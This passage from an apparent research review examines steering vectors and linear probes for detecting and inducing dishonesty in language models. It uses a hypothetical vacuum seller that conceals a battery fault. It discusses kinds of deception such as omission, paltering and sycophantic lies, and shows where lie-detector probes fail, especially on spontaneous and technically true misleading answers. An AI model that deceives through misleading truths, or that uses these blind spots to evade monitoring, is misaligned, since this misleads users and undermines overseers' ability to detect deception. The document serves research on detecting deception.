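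This explanation leaves out the layers between the steering vector and the output. That may be acceptable near the end of the model, but in the four models Billa compared, the logit lens detected nothing in the first 70% to 80% of the layers. Panickssery and colleagues steered refusal and other behaviors most effectively around layer 13 of 32, well before that point. Billa found that a refusal vector worked at the middle layer of a small Llama model, where it separated the two classes almost perfectly. The later layers can evidently turn a difference that has no immediate effect on the output into one that does. The Jacobian J introduced earlier accounts for those layers, so J × v is a better general test than the final step alone.

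A vector can therefore fail even when the two classes are far apart, because the rest of the model must also use the difference between them to produce its answer. For the vacuum seller, activations for disclosures and misleading answers might separate cleanly because the answers mention different things, such as batteries and factory tests, while whether the model warns the customer depends on something else.

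### Behaviors or probable answers?

Separation and steering success might also rise together because both depend on which answers the model is already likely to give. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that vectors meant to represent correctness or safety instead largely track the probability of an answer, which they define as the total probability of all the texts that would express it.

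They first trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, one more probable than the other. The training data contained no correct answers, yet a probe on Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer on a science exam 78% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability. A probe that seems to detect correctness may therefore be measuring how strongly the model favors an answer.

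The steering test used a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model and one fixed vector per dataset, the average difference between correct and wrong answers. On a test of social bias and a test of safety knowledge, the vector favored whichever answer was initially more probable, whether it was correct or wrong.

If Yu and colleagues are right, their account could explain Braun's results. Suppose that the difference within every pair has length 1 and points along the same line, toward the more probable answer. If the target answer is the more probable one in 75% of questions, the differences average to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and steering pushes the wrong way on the other 25%. At 55%, the average is only 0.1, and steering pushes the wrong way on 45%. Low agreement, overlapping activations and unreliable steering would then appear together, whether or not the model represents the behavior itself.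 These numbers are illustrative, and Yu and colleagues did not test their account on Braun's datasets.

They did find that a larger gap in probability produced longer differences that agreed more closely in direction, and that the resulting vectors steered more strongly. Giving the vectors equal length removed much of the advantage in steering strength, which supports the concern about length raised above.

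This account probably doesn't cover all steering. Huan and colleagues' vector made a model instructed to lie answer honestly more often, even though honesty was initially the less common behavior. The reversal that Yu and colleagues report also comes from a single small model choosing between fixed answers. Still, their experiment suggests that someone steering the vacuum seller toward misleading answers should separately test the products for which it already tends to mislead and those for which it tends to disclose. If the vector works only on the first group, it is strengthening existing preferences.

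### Coarse and fine targets

A misleading answer requires more precision than an outright denial, so steering might fail to produce one because it is too imprecise. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how precisely steering can control free text, using 72 concepts arranged in three levels. The first level targets a general aim, such as expressing autonomy. The second targets a particular manner, such as presenting decisions as self-directed choices, and the third targets specific wording, such as the term "self-authored".

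A language model rated from 0 to 4 how well each answer expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The table shows the combined score for Gemma 2-9B, averaged over concepts about language, personality and sentiment.

| Method | General aim | Manner | Specific wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Difference in averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
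| Vector trained on preferred and rejected answers | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |

For general aims, steering with a difference in averages worked about as well as prompting, and for manner it was only slightly worse, but it almost never produced specific wording. Qwen and Llama models showed the same drop. A trained vector performed much better on the same targets, so some of the failure comes from how the researchers computed the original vector. Adding a single vector can produce specific wording at least sometimes, even where the difference in averages does not.

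Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern. Averaged over all strengths, steering with a difference in averages succeeded 9% to 12% of the time for surface features such as emojis and capital letters, 21% to 30% for discourse features such as asking a clarifying question, and 20% to 27% for personas and topics. In Bas and Novak's formatting results, steering toward double spacing worked well, but steering toward capital letters often did worse than prompting.

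However, a narrow target can still be far from the model's ordinary behavior. "Use the word hooray" is a narrow instruction, but an ordinary answer almost never satisfies it by chance. A misleading answer is closer to one that discloses the facts, because the two may share a topic, a tone and most of their facts. Misleading someone is also an abstract aim that many different sentences could achieve, like the targets that steered well. Steering the seller to be misleading might therefore succeed even if steering it to mention a factory test fails.

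### Varying the distance to the target

None of these studies varies only the distance between the starting behavior and the target. The studies by Braun and by Bhattarai and Alhanai mostly contrast a behavior with its opposite. Their values of d' and SNR differ because the behaviors differ, but the questions and the model's initial preferences differ too. Yu and colleagues come closest by comparing small and large gaps, but these are gaps in the probability of answers, not in how similar the behaviors are.

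Such differences between datasets can hide or distort a relationship. When Billa compared ordinary sets of prompts, which varied in format and number of possible answers, the logit lens had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with steering success. The correlations of 0.86 and above come from a set of concepts that Billa built for the purpose, with consistent prompt templates and two possible answers each.

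A direct test could use the same customer questions throughout and steer from disclosure to each of three targets: omission, the factory-test answer and denial. Researchers would measure d' between disclosure and each target at the same layer, then steer with vectors at their natural length and again at equal length. If vector length is the main factor, nearer targets should have shallower slopes at natural length, and equalizing the lengths should remove most of the difference. If the problem is a poorly estimated or inconsistent direction, more inputs should move the wrong way as the target gets closer, and changing the vector's length would not correct that.

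## From honest to subtly misleading answers

We assume that dishonesty comes in degrees when we rank omission, the factory-test answer and denial by their distance from disclosure. If a misleading answer is a milder form of lying, the model's activations for it should fall between those for honest answers and denials, and steering the model partway toward denial might produce it. If it is a different kind of behavior, it may need its own steering vector and probe.

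### Kinds of dishonesty

A lie is usually defined as a statement the speaker believes to be false. It is hard to establish what a language model believes, so researchers often substitute the answer it gives when it has no reason to lie, which we call its own answer. The table lists six kinds of answer, with invented examples from the vacuum seller.

| Kind of answer | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
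| Outright lie | It states something false that contradicts the model's own answer | "No, none that we know of" |
| Omission | It leaves out something important without stating a falsehood | Praising the suction and low noise |
| Misleading truth | It states only true things but invites a false conclusion | "Every battery passes a test before it leaves the factory" |
| White lie | It is meant to help or comfort the listener | Telling someone who can't return the vacuum that the battery will last |
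| Sycophantic lie | It agrees with the user against the model's own answer | Agreeing with a customer who says the battery lasts for years |
| Honest error | It states something false, but the model has no better answer | Denying the fault because the instructions don't mention it |

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first three mechanisms fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, drawing on philosophical work about human deception. It defines deception by its effect, as output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs, so its fabrication category also includes honest errors. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) calls misleading truths paltering.

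The kinds overlap, since the factory-test answer also omits the battery fault, and a white lie can be an outright falsehood or a tactful silence. Sycophancy covers more than lies. Vennemeyer and colleagues separate sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise, such as telling the user "You are fantastic", which can accompany either a correct or a wrong answer.

Some of these differences are matters of degree. "The battery may weaken over time" understates the fault more than "the battery sometimes fails in its second year." Other differences lie in the reason for the answer. "The battery will last for years" could be an outright lie, a white lie, a sycophantic lie or an honest error, depending on what the seller knows and intends. Shi and colleagues make the same point with a model that wrongly tells a user that a supplement has strong evidence behind it. The model may lack accurate information,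 may have learned to agree with users, or may be pursuing a goal that the user's false belief serves.

So no single ordering covers all six kinds, and it's often impossible to tell which kind an answer is from the text alone. This matters for experiments in which a second language model labels the answers. *TactfulToM* (2025), a test of how well models understand white lies, found that models recognize lies that contradict something explicit but struggle when they have to infer deception from the speaker's motives. Activations might distinguish answers that look alike, if the model represents its own answer or its purpose separately from the words it writes.

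### Steering between types of lies

Huan and colleagues built one vector for commission versus omission and another for malicious versus white lies. For each contrast, they wrote 20 topics and 30 pairs of prompt templates, then combined every topic with every pair to get 600 scenarios. In one pair for the contrast between truth and lying, they asked for "some truth about climate change" and "a lie about climate change". They derived the vectors from the activations in the same way as their honesty vector.

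They assumed that the two behaviors in each contrast are opposites, so steering toward omission is the same as steering away from commission. They tested this in conversations where the prompt already told the model to tell a particular type of lie, with 100 test cases for each type. The table gives the share of answers that contained the requested type of lie.

| Steering | White lie | Malicious lie | Commission | Omission |
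|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 56% | 75% | 96% |
| Toward the requested type | 44% | 71% | 95% | 98% |
| Away from the requested type | 9% | 5% | 6% | 13% |

Steering away from a type nearly eliminated it, even though the prompt still asked for it. Steering toward a type had smaller effects, with the clearest increase for commission. Omission was already close to its maximum. For white lies, the 10-percentage-point increase is smaller than the margin of error, about 13 points if the test cases are independent.

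These results are good evidence that the vectors affect which type of lie the model tells, but weaker evidence that the types are opposites, because Huan and colleagues don't report what replaced the suppressed answers. When commission fell from 75% to 6%, the other answers could have been omissions, honest replies or nonsense. A random vector strong enough to disrupt the model could also lower all four rates, though it would be unlikely to raise commission to 95%.

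In their sample answers, the prompt told the model to be a malicious liar, and the user had baked a slightly burnt cake that tasted bad. Steering toward commission made the model claim that every country had banned the cake. Steering toward omission produced "It's quite an interesting flavor profile, isn't it?", which states nothing false and could pass for a misleading truth. Combining the white-lie and honesty vectors made the model call the burnt cake "a bit golden brown". These are single examples, but they suggest that a subtle answer may require combining directions instead of steering more weakly along one.

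The experiment provides little evidence on whether it is easier to steer a model from honesty to omission than from honesty to an outright lie, because both vectors run from one type of lie to another. Huan and colleagues did not measure the steering strength needed for the first move or compare it with the strength needed for the second. They also did not report the angles between the vectors, which would help show whether omission is a step on the way to an outright lie. Their honesty vector, which raised honest answers from 20% to 60%, covers only the move between outright lies and honesty.

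Steering toward honesty also slightly lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 61.3% without steering to 59.4% at half strength and 59.7% at full strength. Steering toward lying at half strength lowered it to 57.1%. If the honesty vector affected only honesty, these scores should have stayed about the same.

### Honest errors and lies

An honest error and a lie can use the same words, so any difference between them must come from how the model arrives at the answer. Huan and colleagues projected activations from correct answers, honest errors and lies onto the two dimensions along which they varied most. The three groups overlapped in the earliest layers. Lies separated from the other two groups in the early and middle layers. Correct answers and honest errors then separated from each other, though they generally stayed closer to each other than to the lies.

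This arrangement would be surprising if the activations mainly encoded falsity, because errors are as false as lies. But the prompts may explain much of it. The model gave both the correct answers and the errors in response to ordinary questions, whereas it produced the lies after an instruction to lie. Activations that encoded only that instruction would show the same pattern.

A second experiment has a similar weakness. Attention blocks contain units called heads, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 of them. Huan and colleagues searched for the heads that contributed most to lying and switched them off. They used questions that the model almost always answered correctly when asked normally and almost always answered falsely when told to lie. With 12 heads switched off, the model still gave some false answers when told to lie, but only about as often as it makes ordinary errors. Asked for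 an untruthful answer about Jeff Bezos, the unaltered model described a cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads switched off it described the founder of Amazon.

So instructed lies depend on parts of the model that ordinary errors don't. But the researchers also found that layers 11 and 12 pass on information from the words in the prompt that ask for a lie. Switching off the heads may therefore have only stopped the model from following the instruction, and may not affect lies it would tell for other reasons.

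*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested lie detectors in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and found that they detected instructed lies much better than spontaneous ones. The detectors separated instructed deception from truthful answers with scores of 0.90 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. For spontaneous deception, the scores were 0.53 to 0.72. At the criterion used, the detector flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one. The researchers note that the missed lies were subtle, so either the missing instruction or the subtlety could explain the drop. A vacuum seller that misleads customers to increase sales would present both difficulties.

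### Where truth probes transfer and where they fail

If all dishonesty shared one direction in the activations, a probe trained on one kind should detect the others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this idea most thoroughly. They began with true and false statements of five types:

- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** water boils at 100°C at sea level.
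- **Logical:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- **Ethical:** judgments of whether an action is wrong.

The ethical set had 4,000 examples, and each of the others had about 1,200. Ying and colleagues wrote the false versions in several ways, including negation, changed quantities and substituted facts, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "not".

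They added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions to get its own answers. They then repeated each question with an invented user biography, such as that of a Stanford physics professor, and the user's preferred answer. The model told a sycophantic lie if it abandoned its own answer for the user's. In the matching honest case, the biography and question were the same, but the user preferred the model's own answer. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe could not tell them apart by detecting agreement. Sycophantic lies were uncommon, at 8.5% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

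For the other kind, expectation-inverted lying, the researchers placed true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement breaks this instruction, so they labeled the true statements as lies. Few people would call these lies, so the set is better understood as a test of whether a probe's output depends on literal truth or on what the user expects.

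Ying and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from layer 33 of the 70-billion-parameter model, averaged over the tokens of each answer. The table gives the main results as AUROC.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | New examples from the same set | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional statements | Empirical statements | 0.99 |
| The five truth types | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
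| Sycophantic lies | Definitional statements | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five truth types | About 0.28 |
| All sets together | Each set | About as high as the best single probe |

Under the equal-spread assumptions used earlier, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a d' of 2.3, and 0.55 to a d' of 0.2. The probes for the five truth types also transferred to some existing tests of deception but not to others. These tests covered concealed insider trading, deliberate underperformance and lying in a role.

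The failure on sycophantic lies is more informative because these lies are the closest to ordinary lying. The model gives one answer when asked neutrally and another to please the user. A probe that separates true from false statements almost perfectly can barely detect this switch. But a probe trained on sycophantic lies detects them well, so the information needed to detect them is present.

An AUROC of 0.28 means that the probe usually ranks the statements backwards, so it still picks up information about truth, and reversing its scores would give 0.72. Some reversal is expected because the training labels called true statements lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a related result from experiments with a game. Probes fitted while the model acted as an ally read the true answer correctly in the middle layers and inverted it only in later ones. A probe can therefore score below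 chance at one layer even when there is an accurate signal at another.

### Does the joint probe find one kind of truth?

The probe trained on all the sets at once worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that some directions work across domains, but that probes trained on a single domain fail to find them. They tested on examples left out of training, so memorization doesn't explain the result.

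But a single direction that works everywhere can be a combination of unrelated signals. In an invented example, each activation has two numbers, and false facts raise only the first while sycophantic lies raise only the second. A probe with weights (1, 0) detects only false facts, and one with weights (0, 1) detects only sycophantic lies. A joint probe with weights (1, 1) detects both, even though the model has no common signal for dishonesty. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be combinations of this kind.

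They also looked for directions that work in only one domain. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process to obtain several general directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 for logical statements to 1.00 for insider trading. After removing the general directions, they trained new probes on single domains. These probes still had high accuracy in their own domain, but most were near chance in the others.

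In another test, they erased the information about one truth type and retrained all the probes. Probes for the remaining types still worked perfectly on their own type, but they transferred to only some of the other types they had transferred to before. This is evidence that some directions are shared by several truth types but not all.

The "spectrum" in the paper's title therefore refers to how widely a direction applies, not to a scale from honest to dishonest. Every example in the five truth types was either true or false, and none was partly misleading. Ying and colleagues could predict most of the pattern of transfer from the angles between the probes, after accounting for how much the data varied along each direction.

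### Sycophantic lies and post-training

Post-training appears to move sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four truth types, leaving out the ethical one, and tested them on sycophantic lies in base and post-trained models. After post-training, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.74 to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The probes' directions were also less similar after post-training.

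The same change appeared in two Qwen models, but only when the researchers restricted the size of the probe's weights more strongly. Even in the base models, transfer was too weak for a useful detector. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic. Both differences arise during post-training, but they did not test whether moving the two directions closer together again would make a model less sycophantic. The sycophantic lies also came from each model's own answers, so base and post-trained models may have lied on different questions.

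In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) found a closer relationship between sycophancy and other falsehoods. Pandey ranked the attention heads in twelve models by how much their output differed between users' correct and incorrect claims, and again by how much it differed between true and false statements. Between 40% and 87% of the top-ranked heads were the same in both rankings. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed the model's accuracy at judging facts (69% to 70%). These heads seem to help the model resist a user's mistake.

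A probe that Pandey trained on the sycophancy prompts also separated true from false statements, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey attributes the weaker transfer in Ying and colleagues' study to probes that use the full activation, so they pick up features specific to one task. But according to Pandey's appendix, the successful probes also used the full activation.

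The labels are a better explanation. Pandey recorded activations before the model answered and labeled every prompt with a mistaken user as positive, whether or not the model then agreed. Ying and colleagues used activations from the answers themselves and labeled them positive only when the model gave up its own answer. Pandey's probe therefore detects that a claim is wrong, while Ying and colleagues' probe detects that the model is going along with one. It is plausible that noticing a false claim resembles other judgments of truth and that going along with one does not. In the vacuum example, a probe might detect that a customer is mistaken about the battery without indicating whether the seller will correct the mistake.

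Pandey found that agreement about opinions relied on many of the same heads, but its direction was almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors, with a cosine similarity between −0.14 and 0.14. Two behaviors can therefore share components and still have separate directions, so neither kind of evidence is enough to determine how similar they are.

### Steering with general and specific directions

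Ying and colleagues tested whether their truth directions affect what a model says, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA, a test with short, checkable answers. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after adding a direction at layer 15. An increase means that the model favors the correct answer more strongly.

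The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small. If the correct answer starts out four times as probable as the wrong one, the increase makes it about 4.2 times as probable, and the decrease makes it about 3.7 times. The changes were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, on the questions where the model was already most confident in the correct answer. Steering had almost no effect where the model initially preferred the wrong answer. The researchers say the directions changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers.

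The comparison also depends on the test, because SimpleQA's factual questions favor directions taken from factual statements. The general direction had to separate sycophantic lies as well, and the direction specific to sycophancy hurt performance even more than the general one. The order could be reversed on a test of whether the model resists a mistaken user.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers repeatedly fitted linear classifiers and used their weights as the directions. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe for truthfulness can steer much less strongly than the difference in averages. Weak steering along a general direction built from classifier weights therefore doesn't show that every general direction would steer weakly. The experiment still supports testing a vector on the particular kind of dishonesty someone wants to change, because a vector that helps with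 facts may not help with sycophancy.

### How many directions encode deception?

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) counted the directions from which a probe could detect deception. They had six Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, write arguments for correct and incorrect answers to exam questions. Probes on the models' activations distinguished the two kinds of argument with over 90% accuracy in the best case, but performed near chance on the smallest models.

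They then trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another, repeating this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones.

Every deceptive example in the study was an argument for a wrong answer, so this result does not mean that the models have 100 kinds of deception. The models may encode the same information in many directions, or different directions may capture different features of a bad argument, such as its tone or its choice of evidence.

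The method can also find several directions when the classes differ along only one. In the earlier example with two channels, the average difference between the classes was (1, 0), but the best probe had weights (1, −1). Removing the probe's direction leaves a difference of (0.5, 0.5), which a second probe can use, so two rounds produce two directions from a single difference. The number of directions found is evidence that removing one doesn't remove all the information about deception, but we can't infer from it how many separate concepts the model uses.

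### Is there a single scale of honesty?

On a single scale, misleading answers would have to fall between truths and lies. The joint probe gives every answer a score, but it was trained only on answers labeled honest or dishonest, so a middle score could reflect mixed evidence rather than a half-honest answer.

The evidence so far favors several partly shared directions. Truth probes transfer well between kinds of factual statement but poorly to sycophantic lies, which should not happen if one signal covered both. Lies also vary by motive, since Huan and colleagues could use a separate vector to change whether a lie was kind or malicious. Each kind of dishonesty may still have a scale, for example from slight to gross exaggeration, but these experiments did not measure one.

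Results are similar for probes trained on different kinds of lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) expected fabrications to be easier to separate from truthful answers than omissions or exaggerations. They trained probes on each kind and on a mixture, then tested them on four other sets of lies. No ranking of the training data held across all four sets. At the earlier of the two layers they examined, exaggerations were the best training data for one set, fabrications for another and omissions for a third. The mixture was never the best.

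On one test set, in which models denied having hazardous knowledge, most probes in the main comparison had an AUROC between 0.12 and 0.19, far below chance. A probe trained on examples from that set reached about 0.95. If these denials were only a stronger or weaker form of the lies used in training, the probes should have detected more or fewer of them, but should not have ranked them backwards. The results do not show whether omissions are harder to detect than fabrications, because the researchers varied the lies used for training but kept the test sets the same. They also did no significance tests.

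### Have misleading truths been tested?

Most research on deception leaves out misleading truths. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks, all of which tested fabrication and 18% of which tested omission. Three touched on pragmatic distortion, but none made it the main subject. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for detecting sabotage, explicitly excludes misleading but true statements and looks only for statements that the model takes to be false.

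Even data sorted by type of lie may not fill the gap. Moustafa and colleagues took their examples from a dataset introduced in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025). Cundy and Gleave count a response as deceptive if earlier text in the conversation directly contradicts it. Under this definition, the denial of the battery fault is deceptive but the factory-test answer is not, because nothing in the seller's instructions contradicts it.

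Huan and colleagues came close to testing misleading truths in their sales experiment. Their annotations distinguish mild lies, which are "misleading but technically true", from severe lies, which contradict the product information. In one conversation, a seller had to answer questions about a bicycle helmet that caused severe allergic reactions in more than 5% of users. Before steering, the seller told a customer with sensitive skin that only a tiny fraction of the cyclists who tested the helmet had had problems. After steering toward honesty, it mentioned the reactions in its first reply to the customer's question, and its honesty score rose from 4 to 7 out of 10. But that score combines every kind of dishonesty, so we can't tell whether steering reduced misleading truths, direct falsehoods or both across the full experiment.

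The most direct test is *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026), which examined whether three open models could deceive without saying anything false. Some did so reliably, especially when the prompt included worked examples. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements were significantly better at detecting lies than this kind of deception.

Researchers have tested probes on misleading answers that contain only true statements, and the usual probes detect these less well than lies. We would expect this from a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones. The activations may still contain signs of the deception. To find out, researchers would need to train a probe on misleading and straightforward answers that all contain only true statements. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends this kind of targeted approach for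 deception in general.

Paltering is common enough to justify the effort. *Machine Bullshit* reports that it became more frequent and more harmful after training on human feedback, and that asking models to reason step by step also increased it. Labeling is the main obstacle. Shi and colleagues point out that testing for omission requires specifying what the model should have said, and testing for misleading truths requires establishing what a listener would infer. A simulated sale makes both easier, because the seller's instructions state the fault and researchers can ask the buyer afterward how long they expect the battery to last.

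## How a detector for one behavior carries over to a similar one

A developer without labeled examples of misleading answers might monitor the vacuum seller with a probe trained on denials. The probe might also catch the factory-test answer, which would be useful transfer. The same geometry that allows this transfer could also make the probe raise a false alarm on an honest "No, none that we know of" about a vacuum with no faults.

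Let w be the probe's weights, and let δ be the average activation for the new cases minus the average for disclosures. The new cases then score w · δ higher than disclosures on average. Dividing by the spread gives

s = (w · δ) / (standard deviation of scores within a class)

This is the d' between disclosures and the new cases along the probe's direction. Suppose the probe's weights are (1, 1), and the factory-test answer differs from disclosure by (2, 0) and the honest "No" by (0, 2). Both differences raise the average score by 2. If the two answers' scores also have the same spread, any criterion flags them equally often, giving hits for the factory-test answer and false alarms for the honest "No".

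### Comparing two detectors on the same data

One way to predict whether a detector will transfer is to train a second probe on the new behavior and compare the two sets of weights. Ordinary cosine similarity is a poor way to compare them because it counts every dimension equally, even those in which activations hardly vary. Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this:

Mahalanobis cosine = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

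Here u and v are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance of the new data, with both classes pooled. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same examples.

Suppose each activation consists of two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The table compares two invented pairs of probes.

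| First probe | Second probe | Ordinary cosine | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (1, −3) | −0.80 | 0.998 |
| (0.1, 1) | (−0.1, 1) | 0.98 | −0.98 |

The probes in the first row give almost identical scores even though they look nearly opposite, because the number they weight differently barely changes across examples. The probes in the second row look nearly identical but rank most examples in opposite orders.

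Real activations also vary mainly along a few directions. In their study of truth types, Ying and colleagues estimated fewer than 200 such directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions. The ordinary cosine between most pairs of probes was close to zero, both when probes transferred almost perfectly, as from definitional to empirical statements, and when they transferred poorly, as from sycophantic lies to definitional statements.

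A similar mismatch appears when the behavior stays the same and the model changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and the other was the developer's chat model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on the main test changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the models trained on reasoning outputs, the old probe would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes if rotation were the only factor. It kept 88% to 98%, because part of the rotation was into directions along which the prompts hardly vary.

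### Why similarity predicts AUROC

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) prove in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* that a detector's AUROC on a new behavior is almost a linear function of its Mahalanobis cosine with the best linear probe for that behavior. They assume that the new behavior's two classes are equally common and that scores within each class are normally distributed.

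The first half of the proof is the formula derived earlier, with s in place of d':

AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

The second half concerns the similarity. We can scale the old detector's scores so that their standard deviation within each class is 1, and shift them so that the class averages are −s/2 and s/2. The gap between the averages adds s²/4 to the variance, which makes the total variance 1 + s²/4. If the new probe separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores are nearly equivalent to the labels, which we can write as −1 and 1. The covariance between the old detector's scores and these labels is s/2, so their correlation is

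similarity ≈ (s/2) / √(1 + s²/4) = s / √(4 + s²)

The table gives values calculated from the two formulas. The last column gives values for a straight line with the same slope as the curve at its center, 1/√π or about 0.56.

| s | AUROC | Similarity | Straight-line estimate of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | −0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

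AUROC and similarity both level off as s grows. When we plot one against the other, the two bends nearly cancel, which leaves an almost straight line. The line stops fitting close to a similarity of 1, where it would give an impossible AUROC of 1.06.

Ying and colleagues tested the relationship on 24 datasets. They fit the new probe and computed the covariance on one half of each new dataset, then measured the old detector's AUROC on the other half. The table gives R², the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight line accounts for.

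| Datasets and model | Mahalanobis cosine | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama 70B (four layers) | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.42 to 0.63 |
| Truthfulness, Llama 8B | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen 7B | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Gender classification, Llama 70B | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| General language tasks, Llama 70B | 0.94 | 0.06 |

When the researchers adjusted each dimension only for its own variance and ignored how the dimensions vary together, R² fell to 0.44 for truthfulness at the main layer and to almost zero for the general language tasks.

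The near-perfect fit is less surprising than it looks. On the data used for fitting, the best linear probe separated the classes by at least 22 standard deviations in every dataset, partly because it had more weights than there were examples, so its scores were almost a copy of the labels. The similarity is therefore close to a measure of how well the old detector separates one half of the data, and AUROC measures the same thing on the other half.

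### Where the prediction breaks down

Computing the similarity requires labeled examples of the new behavior, and anyone who has these can measure the old detector's AUROC on them directly. The result is therefore more useful for explaining transfer than for avoiding testing. It doesn't help a developer who has no examples of misleading answers.

The classes also have to be about equally common. If only 1% of the seller's answers were misleading, a detector with s = 3 would still have an AUROC of 0.98, but its similarity to the best probe would be 0.29 instead of 0.83. In simulations that mixed balanced classes with very rare ones, R² fell to 0.84.

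The third condition, which matters for subtle behaviors, is that some linear probe can separate the new classes well. At s = 0.5, AUROC is 0.64 however well the best probe does, but the similarity is 0.24 if that probe separates the classes almost perfectly and 0.54 if its d' is only 1. When Ying and colleagues simulated tasks in which the best d' ranged from 0.1 to 2, each task had its own slope and the overall R² was 0.67. If honest and misleading answers really overlap, a similarity of 0.5 between two detectors could therefore mean much weaker transfer than it does for plain falsehoods.

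The relationship also weakens when the new probe is a difference in averages, the kind of vector commonly used for steering. R² for truthfulness fell from 0.98 to 0.79. The new probe has to be close to the best linear one, or its scores no longer resemble the labels. The proof allows the old detector to be any direction, including a steering vector.

This is a limit of the formula, not evidence that differences in averages make worse detectors. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on medical questions written in different styles. Detectors built from differences in averages had the same average AUROC as logistic regression (0.72) and scored 0.07 higher on terse clinical notes, the style furthest from the training text.

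Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found a larger advantage for differences in averages when moving probes between models. They matched the activations of six models using 600 unlabeled sentences, then applied each model's probes to the others. For detecting unsafe prompts, differences in averages had a typical AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.91 for logistic regression. They support the explanation that methods that correct for covariance can put large weights on directions along which the original data hardly vary, and small errors in those directions do more damage when the probe is moved.

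On a truthfulness test, simplifying the probe to a difference in averages lowered its AUROC on the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 but slightly raised it on other models, from 0.81 to 0.82. The probe that does best on the original model therefore doesn't always transfer best. These experiments changed the model but not the behavior, so they don't establish that the same trade-off applies when transferring a probe between denial and misleading answers.

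Similarity between probes is also weak evidence about steering, because a probe's weights can point in a very different direction from a steering vector. For 150 probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the typical cosine similarity between a probe's weights and the direction along which the classes differ was only 0.2 to 0.3. Retraining the probes on different questions also changed the weights more than it changed that direction. A high Mahalanobis cosine between a denial probe and a misleading-answer probe would mean that one can replace the other as a detector, but not that steering toward denial produces misleading answers.

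### When the training examples leave the meaning open

A detector's training examples may not determine what its direction detects. Suppose a developer trains a probe only on disclosures and denials. Every denial is false and leaves the customer with a false belief, and every disclosure is neither false nor misleading. The labels "false" and "misleading" are then identical, so fitting a probe to either one gives the same weights. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls this complete agreement between two possible labels *perfect aliasing*.

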